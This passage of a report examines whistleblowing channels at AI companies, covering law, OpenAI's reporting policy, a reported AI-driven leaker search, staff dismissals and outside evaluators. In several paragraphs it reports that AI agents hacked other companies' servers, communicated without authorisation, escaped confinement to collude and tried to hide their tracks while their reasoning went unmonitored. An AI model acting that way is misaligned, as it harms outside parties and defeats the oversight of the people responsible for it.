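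The European Union's whistleblower directive protects a wider group, including contractors, job applicants and former employees, and the EU's AI Act applies it to reports of breaches of that act. The European section of OpenAI's policy reflects the directive. It says OpenAI will not reveal a reporter's name, or information from which the name could be deduced "directly or indirectly", to anyone beyond authorised staff unless the reporter consents or the law requires it. Because a project name or a test result may identify someone, this comes closer than anything in the general policy to covering what text analysis can reveal. But it limits what authorised staff may disclose, and doesn't clearly stop them from running a search themselves.

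The United States has no single federal law protecting AI whistleblowers. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch explain that protections for private employees generally cover specific kinds of wrongdoing, and many AI risks are not yet illegal. In August 2026 Congress was considering three proposals. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect staff who warn of a "substantial and specific" threat to the public or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. A nearly identical amendment to the annual defence bill would also cover contractors. The third proposal, a draft called the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower provisions.

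All three would make retaliation riskier for the company, but someone would still have to prove it. Sayidali and her co-writers, who campaign for stronger protection, describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. They argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and that colleagues decide for themselves why the person lost their job.

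### The reported search for leakers

In February 2026 the technology news site The Information, citing one person familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI's security team was using a special version of ChatGPT to find out who had leaked information to the press. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* describes the method. Security staff give the tool a published article, and it searches internal documents, Slack messages and email for the same information. It then suggests possible sources by showing who had access to the files or channels it found.

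It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way, and The Decoder's account includes no response from the company. Nobody has reported that OpenAI used the tool on safety reports.

The same steps could work on an anonymous report, though. Suppose a report quotes a test result that appears in one document, which 30 people have opened, and in one Slack channel with 12 members. If only four people are on both lists, someone comparing them has nearly identified the writer without using the reporting line's metadata or analysing anyone's writing style. OpenAI promises to respect a reporter's request for anonymity, which arguably rules out such a search, but an explicit ban would be more reassuring.

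OpenAI's procedures may add to the worry. Its policy lists media leaks as misconduct, and the security department is among the teams that receive and investigate misconduct reports. AI safety concerns go to Compliance instead. An employee who has read about the leak search may not be confident that Security and Compliance keep their tools and files separate.

Most of the candour at stake may be in everyday discussion rather than formal reports. OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in everyday discussion, and much of that takes place on Slack. Former employees told The Information that everyone at the 3,000-person company constantly uses Slack to discuss work (Palazzolo, *The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI*). If a researcher becomes more careful there and stops writing remarks like "I think we trained on the test data again", no count of reports will show the change.

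Leaders elsewhere already use AI to learn what staff are saying. Fast Company's *Your boss's AI may already be reading your Slack messages* quotes Marc Benioff, head of Slack's owner, Salesforce, on asking its AI assistant, "What are my employees upset about?" Benioff mentioned direct messages, but a company representative said his remarks referred only to public, companywide channels. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said such monitoring has a chilling effect on workplace speech. This is plausible, but the monitoring experiments suggest the size of the effect could vary widely.

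### Why AI staff may react differently from nurses

AI safety teams are small, and their members work on distinctive problems. Unlike most nurses and deckhands, many have also published research. The evidence on tracing authors therefore applies to them more directly, and some of it comes from reviews by machine learning researchers.

Employees at AI companies are also less likely to be mistaken about what software can do. An AI researcher can paste a draft report into a model and ask who wrote it. The researcher may write more freely if the model fails, but if it identifies them, general assurances about de-identification probably won't help.

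The AI model that analyses a safety report may be the product the report is about. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes how, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into companies, communicated without authorisation and attempted to cover their tracks. Someone reporting such behaviour could reasonably object if a closely related model summarised the report for the safety team. No published study appears to have tested whether models play down reports about themselves. A company could avoid this possible conflict by running another developer's model on its own computers, as the maritime programme did with its near-miss records.

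Because of how AI companies pay, an employee who is dismissed could lose an unusually large amount. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Suppose an employee would lose $2 million in shares if dismissed, and machine reading of reports raises the estimated chance of dismissal from 1% to 2%. The expected loss would rise from $20,000 to $40,000.

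The employee may lose money even if nobody ever identifies them. If the report delays a product and the company's value falls by 5%, the same shares lose $100,000. Neither restricting the software nor perfect anonymity prevents this loss, so the conflict of interest would exist even if a trusted colleague read every report on paper.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. As reasons, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing shares. This is weak evidence about safety reporting because the question also covered concerns about accuracy and capability, and because colleagues in a meeting can see who is speaking. But the answers suggest that money and reputation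 matter at least as much to these workers as the technology of the channel.

Reports may also concern the company's leaders. A hospital can bypass the unit manager and send a nurse's report to a safety department with no stake in the matter. But if an employee reports that executives are launching a model too early, almost everyone inside the company who could receive the report works for those executives, so only the board or someone outside the company is better placed to receive it.

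### Three dismissals and the outside evaluators

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that shows how unclear the limits on safety communication can be. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit, to investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally that he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

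OpenAI disputes the employees' account. It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It has not published the specific reasons. None of these accounts suggests that software analysed a safety report or identified the three employees.

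The dismissals may affect reporting whichever side is right. In their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that OpenAI's handling of the matter had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have an interest in saying so, and they offer no measurements. But the aviation consultant Antonio Cortés warned of the same effect, even when the discipline had another cause.

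The letter asks OpenAI to clarify how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which the existing policy leaves open. Staff may always go to an outside authority, but the policy defines authorities as government bodies, which excludes METR. Unauthorised disclosure to third parties counts as misconduct. OpenAI also says its confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects.

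Outside evaluators have since gained more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

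These evaluators could play a role like NASA's in aviation, receiving reports without the power to punish the person reporting. They understand the technology, and a researcher might find it easier to talk to them than to a compliance officer. But their job is to assess the companies' models and safeguards, and it is unclear whether staff may bring them a concern in confidence. They also depend on the companies for access. An evaluator may expose an employee by publishing something only that employee could have told them, and any conversation over a company's Slack stays on the company's systems.

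Staff have wanted an independent recipient since at least 2024, when current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with companies, regulators or independent organisations, according to TechRepublic. AIWI thinks the evaluation organisations can use Anthropic's internal channel, so they may be able to submit reports as well as receive them.

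### Where software would help

The strongest argument for machine reading applies to the agents' records. Large groups of agents can produce more text than any safety team could read, and a missed warning can have serious consequences. In the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-writers (2026) say OpenAI failed to monitor the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, even after catching them breaking out of confinement to collude. Software could search such records for similar behaviour without reading any staff reports.

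Agent logs, like incident reports, can identify people, since a log usually shows who started the agent. But the company has the log whether or not anyone reports the incident, so managers learn much less about who is willing to speak up from analysing logs than they would from analysing reports.

AI companies probably receive too few staff reports to have much reason to automate reading them. If a company with 3,000 employees received one report a year for every ten employees, it would get 300 a year, or about six a week. If each report took three hours to read and follow up, the total would be 900 hours, about half of one person's working year. NASA receives more than 300 aviation reports on an average day, so it has a much stronger reason to automate.

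Software could still save time when a report is urgent. OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days, so someone who writes on a Friday evening might not hear back until Tuesday. The policy gives no such deadline for AI safety concerns. A program could recognise a report that an AI agent is still out of control and phone the person on duty, even at a weekend. It would not need to identify the reporter, store a summary or assign a cause.

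Some staff might also be more willing to confide in a machine, as people were in the studies of clinical interviews. A tool on the reporter's own device could prompt for missing information and flag details that might identify the reporter, before the company receives anything. The engineer could then decide whether to keep the two-day wait in the report. Removing it would protect the engineer a little, but the company would lose the explanation it most needs.

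### Choices for a company designing a channel

The evidence for each choice differs in strength, and most of it comes from other industries.

| Design choice | Evidence for it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Do not penalise honest mistakes that staff admit | US pilots kept admitting errors to NASA while the regulator could not use their reports against them | Nobody has compared candour with and without this protection |
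| Ban searches for a reporter's identity and uses of reports for discipline | Reports in Denmark halved after outsiders gained access | The Danish case concerned publication, not searches by an employer |
| Let an independent body receive reports and hold any names | Reporting rose sharply when NASA replaced the regulator as recipient | Endorsement by pilots' organisations and visible results may also explain the rise |
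| Have people read staff reports, and use software for agent logs and urgent alerts | People objected to software more when it evaluated them | In other experiments, people preferred software to a human analyst |
| Run any model locally, and do not use one that the report concerns | Maritime and aviation projects kept their reports on local machines | This prevents leaks to outsiders but not misuse by the employer |
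| Reply by a fixed date and say what has changed | Nurses said that a lack of feedback put them off reporting | Feedback may bring more reports without making them franker |
| Tell staff what software reads, including on Slack | A plain lesson about data collection did not make Austrian students more guarded | The students had no job at stake |

Protection for admitted mistakes probably deserves the most attention, because it is the clearest gap in OpenAI's policy and a company can close it without waiting for legislation. It would need the usual exceptions for recklessness and intentional harm. The company would also have to say in advance how it treats common shortcuts, such as reusing an old password. Otherwise, an engineer who admitted to one would have to guess whether it counted as an honest mistake.

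A ban on searching for reporters is harder to design, because companies have legitimate reasons to investigate leaks. Stolen model files could be dangerous, and an employee could misuse the safety channel to hide a theft. Companies could keep the channel's reports in a separate system that the security team's tools cannot reach. Investigators with evidence of a serious crime could then ask an independent person for access to a particular report.

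That would not stop someone from copying a sentence out of a report and pasting it into a Slack search. The company would also need to log searches of its internal messages and let an outsider inspect the log. Embedded evaluators might be able to inspect it if their agreements allowed it. AIWI says many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their companies' whistleblowing policies, and staff who distrust those policies are unlikely to accept a ban that only the company can check.
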